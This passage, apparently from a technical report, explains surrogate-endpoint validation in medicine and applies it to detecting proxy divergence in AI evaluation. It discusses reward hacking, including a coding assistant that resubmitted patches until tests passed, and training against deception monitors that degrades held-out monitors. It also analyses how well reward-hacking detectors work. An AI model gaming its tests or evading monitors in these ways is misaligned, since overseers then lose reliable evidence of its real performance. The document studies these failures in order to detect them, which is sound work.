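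*Preliminary report* (1989) describes a two-stage trial in patients who had at least six extra heartbeats an hour and mild symptoms or none. In the first stage, doctors tried to find a drug that worked for each of 2,309 patients, choosing among encainide, flecainide and moricizine. They succeeded for 1,727 (75%). Only those patients entered the second stage, where they were randomly assigned to receive the active drug or a placebo. Every patient in the comparison had therefore already shown the desired response on the surrogate.

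After an average of ten months, the results for encainide and flecainide were as follows:

| | Active drug | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 730 | 725 |
| Deaths from arrhythmia and nonfatal cardiac arrests | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |
| Deaths from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |

This is about one extra death for every 22 patients treated. The researchers stopped giving both drugs and continued with moricizine. Journal Watch (1991) reports a final count of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the two drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

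If a damaged heart produces both extra beats and sudden death, suppressing the beats leaves the damage. This common cause could explain why the drugs did not help, but not why mortality more than doubled. The drugs must also have done some harm that did not show up in the number of extra beats, and the trial did not establish what it was.

Hsiao and Parast (2026) write in *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience* that regulators approved some drugs because they reduced arrhythmia, and that thousands of people died as a result. They call this the most famous failure of a surrogate.

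### Prentice's criterion

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict definition. M is a surrogate for Y if a valid test of whether the treatment affects M is also a valid test of whether it affects Y. To make this checkable, Prentice required that, given the surrogate, the treatment carries no further information about the outcome. If Z records which treatment a patient received, then

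P(Y | M, Z) = P(Y | M)

M must also predict Y. Prentice stated the criterion for death rates over time, where M is the surrogate's whole history up to each moment. The version above leaves out time.

If Y is a yes-or-no outcome, the criterion implies

P(Y = 1 | Z) = sum over m of P(Y = 1 | M = m) × P(M = m | Z)

The treatment Z appears only in the second factor, so it can change the outcome Y only by changing the surrogate M. Inferring an effect on Y from an effect on M requires the further assumption that the treatment does not raise some patients' risk and lower others' by amounts that cancel exactly.

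Doctors believed that the risk of death rose with the number of extra beats. If they were right, CAST violated the criterion, because two patients with the same number of extra beats must have faced different risks depending on whether they were taking the drug. Had the criterion held, the drug would have reduced deaths by reducing extra beats, but deaths increased.

A surrogate in this sense is valid only for particular treatments. Prentice suggests that blood pressure might serve as a surrogate for heart disease when comparing blood-pressure drugs, but probably not when comparing cholesterol drugs, which can prevent heart disease without changing blood pressure.

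The criterion is also hard to satisfy, as Prentice's example of breast-cancer screening shows. Researchers wanted to judge screening programmes by the number of advanced cancers instead of waiting to count deaths. The definition of "advanced" must be broad enough that women without an advanced cancer have almost no risk of dying from the disease, but narrow enough that women with one face the same risk whether or not they attended screening.

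Checking the criterion requires a randomised trial that recorded both M and Y for each patient. If the criterion holds, the surrogate would have correctly shown whether the treatments in that trial differed. However, a small trial can easily miss a remaining effect of Z. *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* gives this lack of power as a main reason why single trials rarely settle whether the criterion holds.

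A common cause can also mislead the check. Suppose a patient's general health, U, affects both quantities and the treatment raises each of them separately:

M = 2Z + U

Y = 2Z + U + noise

Y then equals M plus noise, so Z adds no information about Y once M is known, and the criterion holds. But M has no effect on Y, so another treatment that raised M by 2 and did nothing else would leave Y unchanged.

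Molenberghs (2002) adds that Prentice's checkable criteria are equivalent to the original definition only when the surrogate and the outcome are both binary. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a set of guidelines, calls the criteria "conceptually important but of limited usefulness in practice".

### The proportion of the effect explained

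A surrogate that captures most of a treatment's effect could still be useful, even though it fails Prentice's test. Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin (1992), in *Statistical Validation of Intermediate Endpoints for Chronic Diseases*, therefore proposed estimating how much it captures:

proportion explained = 1 − (effect of Z on Y after adjusting for M) / (effect of Z on Y)

The proportion is 1 if adjusting for the surrogate removes the whole effect, and 0 if adjusting changes nothing.

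In one trial, 3,806 men with high cholesterol took either cholestyramine, a cholesterol-lowering drug, or a placebo for an average of 7.4 years. The drug reduced heart attacks and deaths from heart disease, with an effect of −0.261 on the log-odds scale. Adjusting for each man's cholesterol one year into the trial shrank the effect to −0.131. The proportion of the effect explained by cholesterol was therefore 1 − 0.131/0.261, or about 50%.

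The 95% confidence interval ran from 7% to 591%. Freedman and colleagues concede that it is too wide to be useful, although it suggests that cholesterol explained at least some of the benefit. The trial was large, but the effect was only about twice its standard error, and dividing one uncertain number by another increases the uncertainty.

They also calculated how strong the effect would need to be. Suppose the surrogate explains the whole effect, and the estimates before and after adjustment are as closely correlated as in the cholesterol trial. If the effect is twice its standard error, a trial has a 39% chance of showing that the surrogate explains at least half of it. At four times the standard error, the chance is 92%, but the cholesterol trial would have needed about 13,000 men to reach that level. The chance of showing that the surrogate explains at least three-quarters of the effect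 is only 73%, even at eight times the standard error.

Calculating the proportion of a treatment's effect explained by a surrogate requires the same data as Prentice's criterion, plus a clear treatment effect on the outcome. Common causes of the surrogate and the outcome distort this proportion too. Let Z be the treatment, M the surrogate, Y the outcome and U the patient's initial health. If M = 2Z + U and Y = M + U, the treatment works entirely through the surrogate and raises Y by 2. But substituting U = M − 2Z gives Y = 2M − 2Z, so the treatment effect adjusted for M is −2 and the calculated proportion is 200%. The adjustment compares treated and untreated patients with the same M, and the treated patients in that comparison started in worse health.

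### Trial-level R²

Buyse and colleagues overcame the lack of power by combining many trials. Each trial supplies one point, with the treatment's effect on the surrogate on the horizontal axis and its effect on the target on the vertical axis. The trial-level R² is the share of the variance in the effects on the target explained by a line fitted to these points.

This measure addresses the developer's question directly because it relates changes in the surrogate to changes in the outcome. The surrogate doesn't have to cause the outcome, as long as treatments that change one also reliably change the other. The measure requires many randomised trials that measured both.

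Suppose five very large trials raised the proxy by 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and the target by 0.5, 0.5, 2, 3.5 and 3.5. The best line is

effect on Y = 0.9 × effect on M − 0.7

with an R² of 0.90. A new treatment that raises the proxy by 0.5 has a predicted effect on the target of −0.25, so a high R² does not mean that every improvement in the proxy is good news. Nor are five points enough to locate the line precisely. The 95% prediction interval for a new trial excludes harm only if the treatment raises the proxy by at least 2.9. With fifty trials scattered around the line in the same way, 1.8 would be enough. Hsiao, Tian and Parast (2025), in *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox*, explain that statisticians call this minimum the surrogate threshold effect.

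Trial-level validation becomes unreliable when the new treatment works differently from those already tested. Fifty trials of drugs that lower blood pressure by the same mechanism would provide little evidence about a drug that lowers it by a different mechanism.

### The surrogate paradox

The surrogate paradox occurs when a treatment improves the surrogate but harms the target. In the simplest case, a treatment raises the surrogate by 2, and each unit of the surrogate adds 1 to the target. The treatment also has a separate harmful effect that subtracts 3. The total effect on the target is

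2 × 1 − 3 = −1

Among patients with the same surrogate value, treated patients have a target value 3 lower, so Prentice's criterion fails. The proportion explained is 1 − (−3)/(−1) = −200%, which is meaningless as a proportion but shows that something is wrong. If a stronger treatment raised the surrogate by more than 3 while the harm stayed at 3, it would do more good than harm.

A separate harmful path is only one way to produce the paradox. In each of these invented cases, the treatment raises the average surrogate by 2:

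| Route | How it works | Change in target |
|---|---|---|
| Separate harm | Each unit of the surrogate adds 1, but the treatment also subtracts 3 | −1 |
| Common cause | Healthy patients have high values of both, but each unit of the surrogate subtracts 0.5 | −1 |
| Uneven effects | In half of the patients the surrogate rises by 5 and each unit adds 0.1; in the other half it falls by 1 and each unit adds 2 | −0.75 |
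| Wider spread | All patients start at 5; half rise to 10 and half fall to 4, but values above 5 bring no further benefit | −0.5 |

In the last two cases, a higher surrogate value never hurts anyone, and the treatment has no side effects. The average surrogate value improves because large gains that matter little to the outcome outweigh small losses that matter a lot.

The first two cases can be impossible to tell apart. Let M = U + e in untreated patients, where U is health and e is unrelated variation, both normal with a variance of 1, and let Y = 3U − 0.5M. Untreated patients with a surrogate value of m have an average target of m. Treated patients with the same surrogate value have an average target of m − 3, because part of their score came from the treatment rather than good health. A trial would find the same averages if the treatment had a separate harmful effect of 3. In CAST, too,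 the death counts alone could not show how the drugs caused harm.

Three conditions together rule out the paradox. The treatment must shift the whole distribution of the surrogate upwards, not just its average. Among untreated patients, the average target must never fall as the surrogate rises. And at every surrogate value, the average target must be at least as high for treated patients as for untreated ones. Hsiao and colleagues point out that conditions of this kind are sufficient but not necessary, so a surrogate that violates one may still lead to the right conclusion about the treatment.

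### Transportability

Researchers can check those conditions only in a trial where they measured the target and so don't need a surrogate. They use the surrogate in the next trial, where they don't measure the target. This requires transportability, the assumption that what held in the first trial also holds in the second. Usually, this means that patients in the same treatment group with the same surrogate value have the same average outcome in both trials. The assumption allows covariate shift in the surrogate but not concept shift.

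The assumption sometimes holds. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the diabetes drug Jardiance because it affected blood glucose, and two years later a study found that it also reduced cardiovascular deaths. But the FDA also approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab because it reduced plaque in the brain. Hsiao and colleagues write that later results showed no effect on how patients fared, and the manufacturer withdrew the drug.

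Freedman and colleagues suggest that a surrogate validated for one treatment may also be valid for others that affect the disease through the same pathway. This is reasonable, but it requires enough biological knowledge to identify the pathway and to rule out other important effects of the new drug.

Findings about the target itself also need justification before they are applied to a new population. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors have extended CAST's result too far, from recent heart-attack patients to people with quite different heart conditions whom the trial never studied.

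### Resilience measures

Hsiao and colleagues replace the assumption that the relation stays the same with the assumption that it does not change too much. An earlier trial measured both the surrogate and the target, while a new one measured only the surrogate. Their method has four steps:

1. From the earlier trial, estimate one curve for treated patients and one for untreated patients, each giving the average target at every surrogate value.
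2. Add a random smooth deviation to each curve.
3. Apply the altered curves to the surrogate values in the new trial and calculate the treatment's effect on the target.
4. Repeat this several hundred times.

The resilience probability is the share of repetitions in which the effect is negative. Despite its name, it is a probability of harm, so a low value is good. The resilience bound is a low percentile of the simulated effects, such as the 10th. The resilience set contains every combination of deviation size and smoothness that keeps this bound at zero or above.

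The deviations can come from polynomials, from sums of sine and cosine waves, or from a Gaussian process, which generates random smooth curves. A Gaussian process has two settings: σ², the variance of the deviations, and θ, which controls how gradually they change along the curve. The simulated effects then follow a normal distribution with some mean m and standard deviation s, so

probability of harm = Φ(−m/s)

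where Φ is the standard normal distribution function.

The application used two HIV trials that each compared two-drug with three-drug treatment. The surrogate was the change in CD4 cell count over 24 weeks, and the target was the change in the amount of virus in the blood. The earlier trial, ACTG 320, had both measurements for 830 patients. The later one, ACTG 193A, had only CD4 counts, for 352 patients. With σ² = 1.25 and θ = 2, the probability of harm was 1.4% (7 of 500 simulations), and the resilience bound was 0.41.

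These two results imply that the simulated effects had a mean of about 0.98 and a standard deviation of about 0.45. Raising σ² from 1.25 to 5 would double the standard deviation, increase the probability of harm to about 14%, and make the bound negative. Hsiao and colleagues chose σ² by hand and say that they have no clear way to estimate it from a single earlier trial. The reported standard error of 1.4 percentage points does not include this uncertainty. The resilience set is more informative than the single probability because it lets readers see how much the relation could change before the conclusion no longer held.

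The later trial has no virus measurements, so the HIV result cannot be checked against them. The amount of virus is also a proxy for how long and how well patients live.

Hsiao and Parast remove the need to choose σ² by hand when several earlier trials are available. They fit a common curve to all the trials and estimate how much individual trials vary around it. In their simulations, the method worked well with a flexible curve but could fail badly with a straight line. In one setting, the true probability of harm was 8%, and the average estimate was 8% with a flexible curve but 84% with a straight line.

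Their application is less convincing. They took data from a comparison of two schizophrenia drugs and treated each of 28 psychiatrists as a separate trial. The surrogate was improvement on an 18-item symptom scale, and the target was improvement on a 30-item scale. They set aside two psychiatrists, one whose patients showed the paradox and one whose patients did not, and used the other 26 as earlier trials. The estimated probability of harm was 15% for the first and 2% for the second.

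Hsiao and Parast take this as evidence that the method can tell the two situations apart. But the standard errors were 35 and 31 percentage points, far larger than the difference. A psychiatrist needed only six patients in each group to be included, so the apparent paradox may have been due to chance.

### Effects that nobody can observe together

Even a trial that measures everything can't show how the drug affects each patient, because no patient both takes the drug and goes without it. Suppose half of the patients recover in each group. The drug may do nothing, or it may cure everyone who would have stayed ill and keep everyone else from recovering, and the data would be the same in both cases.

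This matters if the aim is to predict each individual's benefit from the change in that person's surrogate. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers*, let ΔY be an individual's treatment effect on the target and ΔM the effect on a transformed version of the surrogate. They measure the surrogate's usefulness by how much it reduces the squared error in predicting ΔY, compared with always predicting zero:

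usefulness = mean(ΔY²) − mean((ΔY − ΔM)²) = 2 × mean(ΔM × ΔY) − mean(ΔM²)

The mean of ΔM × ΔY depends on how a patient's results with treatment relate to that patient's results without it, which no trial can observe. Liu and colleagues therefore calculate usefulness under every form of this dependence they consider admissible, and choose the transformation with the highest worst-case usefulness. Ignoring the surrogate always scores zero, so under this method, the surrogate should be ignored if no transformation has a worst case above zero.

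A positive worst case guarantees that ΔM × ΔY is positive on average under every admissible dependence, but it does not by itself rule out the surrogate paradox for average effects. For example, a treatment might raise the surrogate by 1 on average and lower the target by 1 on average. If the covariance of ΔM and ΔY is 3, the mean of ΔM × ΔY is 3 − 1 = 2. If the variance of ΔM is 2, usefulness is 2 × 2 − 3 = 1, which is still positive. Liu and colleagues give additional conditions that exclude the paradox.

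Their method also handles new populations, but only under covariate shift in patients' recorded characteristics, such as age. The resilience measures also allow concept shift. The two approaches therefore address different unknowns, and a surrogate that passes one test has given no evidence that it would pass the other.

### Changes in training as treatments

The medical terms have natural counterparts in AI evaluation:

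| Medicine | AI evaluation |
|---|---|
| Treatment | A change in training or in how the system runs |
| Patient | A task |
| Surrogate | The score on that task |
| Outcome | Whether the result is useful, such as whether a reviewer accepts a patch |
| Randomised trial | Tasks assigned at random to the old or new version, with scores and outcomes both recorded |

AI researchers have already adopted some of these criteria. Tripuraneni and colleagues rate proxies by their correlation with the target across experiments, which is closely related to the trial-level R², though they study online services, not language-model training. Landesberg and Narayan test whether an AI grader's calibration carries over to a new system, which is a test of transportability. The papers on Prentice's criterion, the proportion explained and the resilience measures use medical examples, so applying their methods to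 changes in training is a proposed extension.

Prentice's criterion would have revealed the problem with the coding assistant that resubmitted patches until the tests passed. Reviewers accepted a smaller share of the passing patches from the version with retries, so knowing which version wrote a passing patch helps predict the verdict, which violates the criterion. A causal Goodhart effect appears in trial data as this kind of violation. The proportion explained is undefined here because total acceptance did not change, so the formula would divide by zero.

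The check is feasible for a single change, but the result applies only to that change. If reviewers accept 50% of passing patches from the old version and 46% from the new one, detecting the difference with 80% power takes about 2,400 passing patches from each version.

Trial-level validation is much more expensive than individual-level validation. Suppose a developer tests 20 changes in training, and for each one reviewers judge 2,000 patches from the old version and 2,000 from the new one. That requires 20 training runs and 80,000 reviews. If acceptance is near 50%, each estimated effect has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. If the true effects have a standard deviation of 2 points, even a perfect surrogate would have an expected R² of only about 4/(4 + 2.5) = 0.62, unless the analysis corrected for the noise.

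Few AI evaluations have such data. A new model usually combines many changes, so comparing it with its predecessor gives only one data point. Developers also keep inventing new training methods, so past changes may not represent future ones. Online services can collect such data more easily because they can run many small experiments on live users and record what those users do later.

The resilience measures need less data, but they are weaker when the treatment is training against the score itself. They centre the random curves on the old relation, so a change for the better is as likely as a change for the worse. Optimising a proxy tends to shift the relation downwards, so that the same score corresponds to less of the target. In the HIV example, lowering the curve for treated patients by 0.5 would raise the probability of harm from 1.4% to about 14%. A developer would need to estimate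 this downward shift from earlier training runs whose outputs people had judged.

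## Detecting divergence without measuring the target

Without further assumptions, developers can't tell from the inputs and proxy readings alone whether a proxy still works. They would like to, because measuring the target is slow and expensive.

### Two worlds with the same readings

The coding assistant's tasks and test results are the same whether its reviewers keep their old standard or become stricter about short tasks, as in the earlier example of concept shift. The divergence D is 0 in the first case and 14.4 points in the second.

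Any diagnostic that uses only the calibration data, the new tasks and the new test results must give the same answer whether or not the reviewers have become stricter, because those data are the same in both cases. An estimate of 0 is off by 14.4 points if the reviewers have become stricter. An estimate of 7.2 is off by 7.2 points in either case, and any other estimate is off by more than that in one of them. Adding a million tasks would not help, and neither would adding another automatic score, because that score could also be the same in both cases.

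Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove a formal version for classifiers, which are models that assign a label to each input. They suppose that an analyst knows the joint distribution of inputs and correct labels in the calibration population P, but only the distribution of inputs in the population of use Q. If the classifier could be any classifier at all, the analyst can work out its accuracy under Q if and only if the data and the assumptions about the shift leave just one possibility for

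Q(correct label | input)

Estimating the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier is as hard as finding the best possible one, because both require knowing Q(correct label | input). Suppose two versions of this distribution, A and B, both fit what the analyst knows. A classifier that picks a label more likely under A wherever the two differ is more accurate under A than under B. The analyst can't tell which version is true, so they can't determine the classifier's accuracy. An analyst who did know Q(correct label | input) could build the best possible classifier by picking the most likely label for every input.

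It follows that no single method works for every kind of shift. Suppose a screening test is positive for 90% of ill people and 30% of healthy people, and half of a clinic's patients are ill. Then 60% of results are positive, and the test is right for 80% of patients. At a new clinic, only 36% of results are positive, and nobody knows who is ill. There are at least two explanations:

- Only 10% of the new patients are ill, and the test works as before in ill and healthy people. It is then right for 72% of patients.
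- A positive result still means a 75% chance of illness, and a negative result a 12.5% chance. The test is then right for 83% of patients.

Both explanations fit the results exactly, but accuracy has fallen under one and risen under the other. A doctor who knows that the new clinic screens the general public would choose the explanation with fewer ill patients, but that knowledge doesn't come from the test results. Every method below needs an assumption of this kind.

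### Tests for a change in the inputs

A two-sample test checks whether new inputs come from the same distribution as old ones. In a common version, an analyst

1. takes a sample of inputs from P and another from Q,
2. reduces each input to a few numbers,
3. measures the distance between the two sets of numbers, and
4. shuffles the old and new inputs together many times to see how often chance alone produces a distance as large.

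A two-sample test compares data from before and after a possible shift, and raises an alarm if chance would rarely produce a difference as large as the one observed. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared several ways of detecting shifts and got the best results from two-sample tests that used a previously trained classifier to reduce the dimensionality of the inputs.

An alarm of this kind concerns the inputs. To treat it as a warning about the proxy, one has to assume that the proxy fails when the inputs change and not otherwise. The coding example shows how either can happen without the other:

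| What changes | Do the inputs change? | D |
|---|---|---|
| Short tasks fall from 80% to 78% | Slightly | 0.5 points |
| Short tasks fall from 80% to 20% | Greatly | 14.4 points |
| Reviewers become stricter about short tasks | No | 14.4 points |

With 10,000 tasks from each period, a test of the share of short tasks at the usual 5% significance level would detect the fall from 80% to 78% about 93% of the time, even though the proxy is only half a point off. If the reviewers become stricter, the same test raises an alarm 5% of the time, the same rate as when nothing has changed. Larger samples make the test more likely to flag the harmless change in task length but don't help it detect the harmful change in reviewers' standards.

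Rabanser and colleagues treat detecting a shift and judging whether it does harm as separate problems. To judge harm, they found it useful to train a model to tell old inputs from new ones. A developer can then examine the inputs that the model most confidently identifies as new to see what has changed, such as a run of tasks in an unfamiliar programming language. Determining whether the proxy fails on those tasks still requires information about the target.

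### Thresholded confidence

Garg and colleagues propose average thresholded confidence, a method that estimates accuracy itself. It uses the confidence that most classifiers attach to each answer. On labelled calibration data, the method finds the cut-off at which the share of answers with confidence above it equals the classifier's accuracy. The estimated accuracy on new data is the share of answers above the same cut-off.

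Suppose a classifier gets 7 of 10 calibration cases right, and its confidences are

0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.92, 0.88, 0.83, 0.78, 0.71, 0.64, 0.55

A cut-off of 0.75 leaves seven answers above it. On ten new cases, the confidences are

0.98, 0.93, 0.86, 0.81, 0.77, 0.72, 0.69, 0.63, 0.58, 0.52

Five are above 0.75, so the estimated accuracy is 50%.

The seven answers above the cut-off need not be the seven correct ones. The accuracy is the share of answers that are correct and above the cut-off plus the share that are correct and below it. The estimate is the share that are correct and above plus the share that are wrong and above. The two are equal exactly when

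share wrong and above the cut-off = share correct and below it

The analyst arranges this balance on the calibration data and assumes that it holds on the new data too.

The accuracy estimate can be wrong when a classifier is confidently wrong. If a tax rule changes after training, a model may answer questions about it with the same confidence as before. An estimate of 70% would then stay at 70% even if every answer were now wrong. Garg and colleagues also describe a subtler failure in a simple model with one reliable feature and one misleading one. The method estimates accuracy exactly if only the link between the misleading feature and the label changes, but it overestimates accuracy if the reliable feature's values move closer to the boundary between the two classes.

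In experiments, the method was usually more accurate than other methods, but its errors depended heavily on the kind of shift. With confidences rescaled to fit the calibration data, its average error was 0.8 percentage points on natural variants of ImageNet, compared with 6.0 for simply averaging the confidences. With a small language model, its error was 1.6 points on Amazon reviews and about 7 on online comments. On one set of images with new kinds of object in familiar categories, it was 18 points. An analyst without labels could not directly tell which of these errors to expect.

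Estimating accuracy from confidence looks especially doubtful for reward models under optimisation. A reward model that greatly overrates a stock phrase is very confident in the comparisons that the phrase causes it to get wrong. As training makes the phrase more common in the new policy's answers, the reward model would become more confident when comparing them with the old policy's answers, and its estimated accuracy could rise while its true accuracy fell.

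### Agreement between models

Another way to estimate accuracy without labels is to compare several models with one another. Two classifiers agree on an input if they give it the same label, so measuring how often they agree doesn't require knowing the correct label. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, compared this agreement on familiar and shifted data. Where the accuracies of many neural networks on the two kinds of data fell on a line, as Miller and colleagues had found, the agreement rates of pairs of networks also fell on a line, with nearly the same slope and intercept.

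An analyst can therefore fit the line to agreement rates and apply it to accuracies. Here is a minimal example with two pairs of models, with probit values in brackets:

| | Familiar data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement of pair 1 | 84.1% (1.0) | 75.8% (0.7) |
| Agreement of pair 2 | 97.7% (2.0) | 94.5% (1.6) |
| Accuracy of one model | 93.3% (1.5) | unknown |

The line through the two pairs is

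new = 0.9 × familiar − 0.2

If the line has a slope of 0.9 and an intercept of −0.2, a model with a probit accuracy of 1.5 on familiar data should have 0.9 × 1.5 − 0.2 = 1.15 on the new data, which corresponds to 87.5% accuracy. A real application fits the line to many pairs of models. Baek and colleagues' best version also uses how often each model agrees with the others on the new data.

The method's average error was 1.1 percentage points on one repetition of CIFAR-10, 3.9 on another and 2.1 on the repetition of ImageNet. Developers can use copies saved during a single training run instead of a large collection of separately trained models, which gave average errors of 2.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.6 on ImageNet.

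Unlike thresholded confidence, this method lets an analyst check the estimates without labels, by seeing whether the agreement rates fall on a line. On the hospital images in Camelyon17, neither the accuracies nor the agreement rates did (R² = 0.23 for agreement). An analyst could therefore have distrusted the estimates, which were off by 5.5 points on average. On the wildlife photographs, the R² for agreement was 0.42 and the average error was 5.0 points.

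The check can still pass when the estimate is wrong. If every model learned the old tax rule, they would all keep giving the old answer after the rule changed. Their agreement rates would stay the same, so the analyst would predict no loss of accuracy. The inference from a line in agreement to a line in accuracy rests on a regularity that Baek and colleagues observed across more than 20 benchmarks, not on a theorem. The regularity also failed for other kinds of model, such as random forests, whose agreement rates could lie on a line with a different slope from their accuracies.

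Baek and colleagues worked mainly with image classifiers, and both estimates are easiest to use when a model chooses from a fixed list of labels. Language models that write free text rarely produce identical answers, so a person or another model has to decide which answers mean the same thing. If another language model decides, its judgement is another proxy. Ulurmak and Kurban warn that evaluating language models with other language models adds uncertainty unless people or actual task results anchor the judgements.

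### Disagreement among proxies

Developers often have several proxies for the same target, such as automated tests, an AI judge and a reward model. Suppose two of them predict the target through calibrated functions f₁ and f₂. Subtracting one divergence from the other removes the target:

D₁ − D₂ = mean over Q of f₁(M₁) − mean over Q of f₂(M₂)

Computing the right-hand side doesn't require measuring Y. If the tests predict that reviewers will accept 43% of patches and the judge predicts 33%, the two divergences differ by 10 points, so at least one proxy is off by 5 points or more. Apart from sampling error, this conclusion holds under any shift, but it doesn't show which proxy is off by that much.

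If both proxies predict 43%, we know only that D₁ = D₂. Both could be accurate, or both could be 14 points too high. Their agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy if they tend to fail together. Suppose each has a 10% chance of overrating the new cases by 15 points and is otherwise accurate. If the failures are independent, the proxies agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), and when they agree, both are wrong only 1.2% of the time. If the failures always coincide, the proxies always agree and both are wrong 10% of the time, so their agreement is no evidence that they are accurate.

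Garg and colleagues tested a method that trains two copies of a classifier on the same data, with different random settings, and uses their rate of disagreement as an estimate of their error rate. If each input has one correct label, two copies that disagree can't both be right, so their average error rate is at least half their rate of disagreement. Their disagreement sets no upper limit on the error rate, because they can agree on a wrong label. The estimate was off by 6 percentage points on natural variants of ImageNet and by 30 on the pictures with new kinds of object, probably because the copies had learned from the same training pictures and made the same mistakes.

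Proxies for a language model's quality can share errors, as when two AI judges both prefer long answers.

Training can also damage a proxy that a developer has deliberately held out. *held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained* describes preliminary experiments with two detectors of bad behaviour: a language model that monitors outputs, and a probe, which is a simple classifier for detecting deception in a model's internal activity. Training against either one sometimes made the other worse. A developer who holds out one proxy therefore needs some reason to believe that it will still work after training against the other.

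### Perturbation tests

A perturbation test changes a feature of an answer that should not affect its score and checks whether the score moves. Suppose the change leaves the answer's true quality the same, but a grader predicts a quality of 7 for the original and 8 for the altered version. At least one prediction is then off by half a point or more. We can conclude this without knowing the true quality.

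The same test can show where a gain in reward came from. Suppose training raises a writing assistant's average reward from 5.0 to 6.0. The developer then removes the headings and bold type from the old and new answers and scores them again:

| | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original formatting | 5.0 | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| Plain text | 4.9 | 5.2 | 0.3 |

Removing the formatting eliminates 70% of the gain. If formatting makes no difference to readers, most of the apparent improvement came from a quirk of the reward model.

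A reward model's preference for headings is evidence of divergence only if headings don't make answers better. They may help readers find their way through a long set of instructions, in which case the preference is correct. The developer could check by asking people to compare some answers with and without headings, but that means measuring the target on a small sample.

A perturbation test covers only the features that somebody thought to change, so a proxy can pass the test and still fail. For example, if training has taught the assistant to make false claims more confidently, and the reward model scores confident answers higher, removing the headings would not reveal the problem.

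Changing the question instead of the answer, as the paraphrased benchmarks do, tests the model rather than the grader. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues applied such tests to language models trained with reinforcement learning. They first compared training on a benchmark's own training questions with training directly on its test questions. The scores were almost the same, so they conclude that these benchmarks can no longer reliably detect further progress.

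A small gap alone is ambiguous, because a model that had mastered the subject would also gain little from seeing the test questions. The stress tests make mastery a less plausible explanation, because the trained models scored well on the benchmark but struggled when the distribution or difficulty of the questions changed, and on counterfactual versions. These tests still need labels. For example, someone who changes the numbers in a math problem has to work out the new answer before scoring the model.

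### The Evaluator Stress Test

*Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025; revised and retitled January 2026) proposes a perturbation method for detecting reward hacking. Across 15 reinforcement-learning environments and 2,156 expert-annotated episodes, the method had a reported precision of 78.4% (the share of its alarms that were correct) and recall of 81.7% (the share of the hacking that it caught).

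The July 2025 version, *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, reports the same precision and recall for the same number of environments and annotated episodes, but attributes them to a combination of six detectors. None of the six perturbs anything, so the figures are weak evidence that perturbation tests work.

Results from detectors that use the true reward are weak evidence about detecting divergence without measuring the target. One such detector compares the ratio of proxy reward to true reward with its usual value. Another raises an alarm when the correlation between the two rewards falls more than 0.5 below its expected level. The types of hacking that these two detectors look for made up 71% of all the hacking the experts found. The measures that Sahoo and Shenk used on their legal model also need the true reward.

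Shihab and colleagues removed each detector in turn, but never removed the two that use the true reward at the same time, so their results don't show how well the others would work without it. A general anomaly detector that they tested for comparison may be a better guide. It learned what normal episodes look like from their states, actions and rewards, and flagged episodes it reconstructed badly. Its precision was 72.4% and its recall was 67.1%.

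Taking the headline figures at face value, one can work out the missed and false alarms. The experts found hacking in 21.3% of the annotated episodes, or about 459. If the overall rates apply to the whole set, the counts are roughly as follows:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 375 | 84 | 459 |
| No hacking | 103 | 1,594 | 1,697 |
| Total | 478 | 1,678 | 2,156 |

The detectors miss nearly one in five hacking episodes. They raise a false alarm in 6.1% of clean episodes, and about one in five of all their alarms is false.

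Precision would be much lower where hacking is rare. If 1% of 10,000 episodes involved hacking and the detectors performed as before, they would catch 82 of the 100 hacking episodes and raise about 600 false alarms, so only 12% of alarms would be correct. Shihab and colleagues estimate that a stricter threshold would raise precision on their own data to 85–90% but lower recall to 65–70%.

A developer could examine all of the roughly 680 flagged episodes and discard the false alarms. This would not find the 18 missed episodes, which would be among the more than 9,300 without an alarm.

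## Detecting and correcting divergence with a sample of target measurements

An audit sample is a set of cases, drawn from the population the proxy is used on, for which somebody measures the target directly. A few hundred new verdicts from reviewers can show whether they have changed their standard, which can't be determined from inputs and proxy readings alone. Developers can use the same verdicts to correct the proxy's average and to look for the cause of the divergence.

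### Prediction-powered inference

Suppose an AI judge scores 10,000 of a chatbot's answers, giving 1 to those it approves and 0 to the rest, and the scores average 0.70. The target is whether a human expert would approve. Experts review another 400 of the chatbot's answers to the same users, chosen at random, and the judge scores those too. The judge approves 49 answers that the experts reject, and rejects 17 that they approve. Its scores are therefore too high by (49 − 17)/400 = 0.08 on average, and the corrected estimate of expert approval is 0.70 − 0.08 = 0.62.

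Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. With f for the proxy's prediction, N unaudited cases and n audited ones, the formula is

estimate = mean of f over the N cases + mean of (Y − f) over the n audited cases

Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give its variance as

var(f)/N + var(Y − f)/n

Here the errors have a standard deviation of 0.40, so the estimate's variance is 0.21/10,000 + 0.16/400 = 0.00042. The standard error is about 0.02, and the 95% margin is about ±0.04. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the 400 audits, so scoring another 100,000 answers with the judge would hardly reduce it.

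Without the correction, the developer would report 0.70 ± 0.01, an interval that excludes the true value. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) reports that intervals that ignored prediction errors missed the true value in all of its applications. Landesberg and Narayan found that 95% intervals based on an AI judge's raw scores also missed it in all 50 of their runs.

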